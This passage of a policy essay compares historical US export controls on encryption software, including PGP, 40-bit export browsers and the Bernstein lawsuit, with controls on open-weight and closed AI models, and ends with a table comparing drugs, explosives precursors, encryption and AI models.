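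Cyberattacks have no equivalent physical input, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. Controls on physical goods can therefore partly compensate for publishing a model with dangerous biological knowledge, but not for publishing one that writes attack code.

### Encryption software and export law

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a modern computer can search quickly. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many, far too many for any computer to search.

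In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. Products with 40-bit keys were much easier to export, so the software company Netscape made a 128-bit browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher found the key to a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines.

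By then anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it free. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press had meanwhile printed the program's source code as a book. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so a reader overseas could legally scan the pages and turn them into working software.

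Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 to challenge the law. A district judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and in May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on that speech. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no right to a prompt decision or a proper review in court. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

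In January 2000, new rules let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. People could also publish source code online if they notified the government. The government changed the rules partly because of lawsuits, but also because online shopping needed strong encryption and American companies were losing sales to foreign ones. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

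Export controls on encryption mainly delayed strong encryption for people who used whatever came with their browser. That may have helped American intelligence agencies for some years, because much of the world's traffic stayed easy to read. The controls did little to stop criminals from using strong encryption if they were willing to install PGP. Software support for the weaker encryption also outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the short keys once required for export.

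### How far the comparison with weights holds

Like PGP, a set of weights is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing and nobody can recall. Today's export rules exempt published software, which leaves open weights in much the same position as PGP after 2000. Foreign substitutes also weaken controls on weights, as they did with encryption, because Chinese developers publish strong models just as foreign companies sold strong encryption.

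The main difference is that thousands of programmers could have written PGP, while only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Zimmermann needed only a home computer because the mathematics was already in print. A government knows which frontier AI companies are in its territory and can reach them before they publish anything. This advantage will shrink as training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper. PGP also ran on any personal computer, whereas the largest open models need a rack of data-centre processors or a company to host them.

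Encryption is also mainly a defensive tool. Wider use protects more bank details and private messages, and the drawbacks fall largely on police and intelligence agencies. A model that can find software flaws or help make a virus may help attackers at least as much as defenders. Relaxing encryption controls in 2000 turned out well for online commerce, but this is weak evidence that publishing a dangerous model would too.

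Regulators could define strong encryption by key length, but no single number measures how dangerous a model is. Even the 40-bit key limit became a poor standard as computers got faster. A threshold based on training operations will also become outdated, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations.

The legal comparison is also uncertain. A court could accept Bernstein's argument that his program was speech and still decide that weights are not, because mathematicians write and read programs like his to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a trillion weights that way.

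The table compares the three goods with AI, and separates closed models from open ones because they differ on nearly every point.

| | Illegal drugs | Explosives precursors | Encryption software | Closed AI models | Open-weight AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | High, since someone has to make and smuggle every gram | Low per kilogram, but every kilogram has to be made | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for the developer, and customers get no copy | Almost nothing |
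| Need for physical inputs | Crops or precursor chemicals | Industrial chemicals | An ordinary computer | Thousands of processors to train, and the provider's servers to run | Thousands of processors to train, and anything from a gaming card to a rack of processors to run |
| Number of suppliers | Very large, with about 1 million Americans selling cocaine each year in the 1990s | Few manufacturers but many shops | Hundreds by 1999 | A few at the frontier | Few leading developers, dozens of hosts and anyone with a copy |
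| Traceability of buyers | Low | High for restricted products, low for the rest | Very low | High if the provider checks identity | Very low for downloads, higher for customers of a host |
| Possibility of recall | Police can seize stock, but dealers replace it | Sellers can withdraw unsold stock | None | The provider can withdraw access unless someone has stolen the weights | None |
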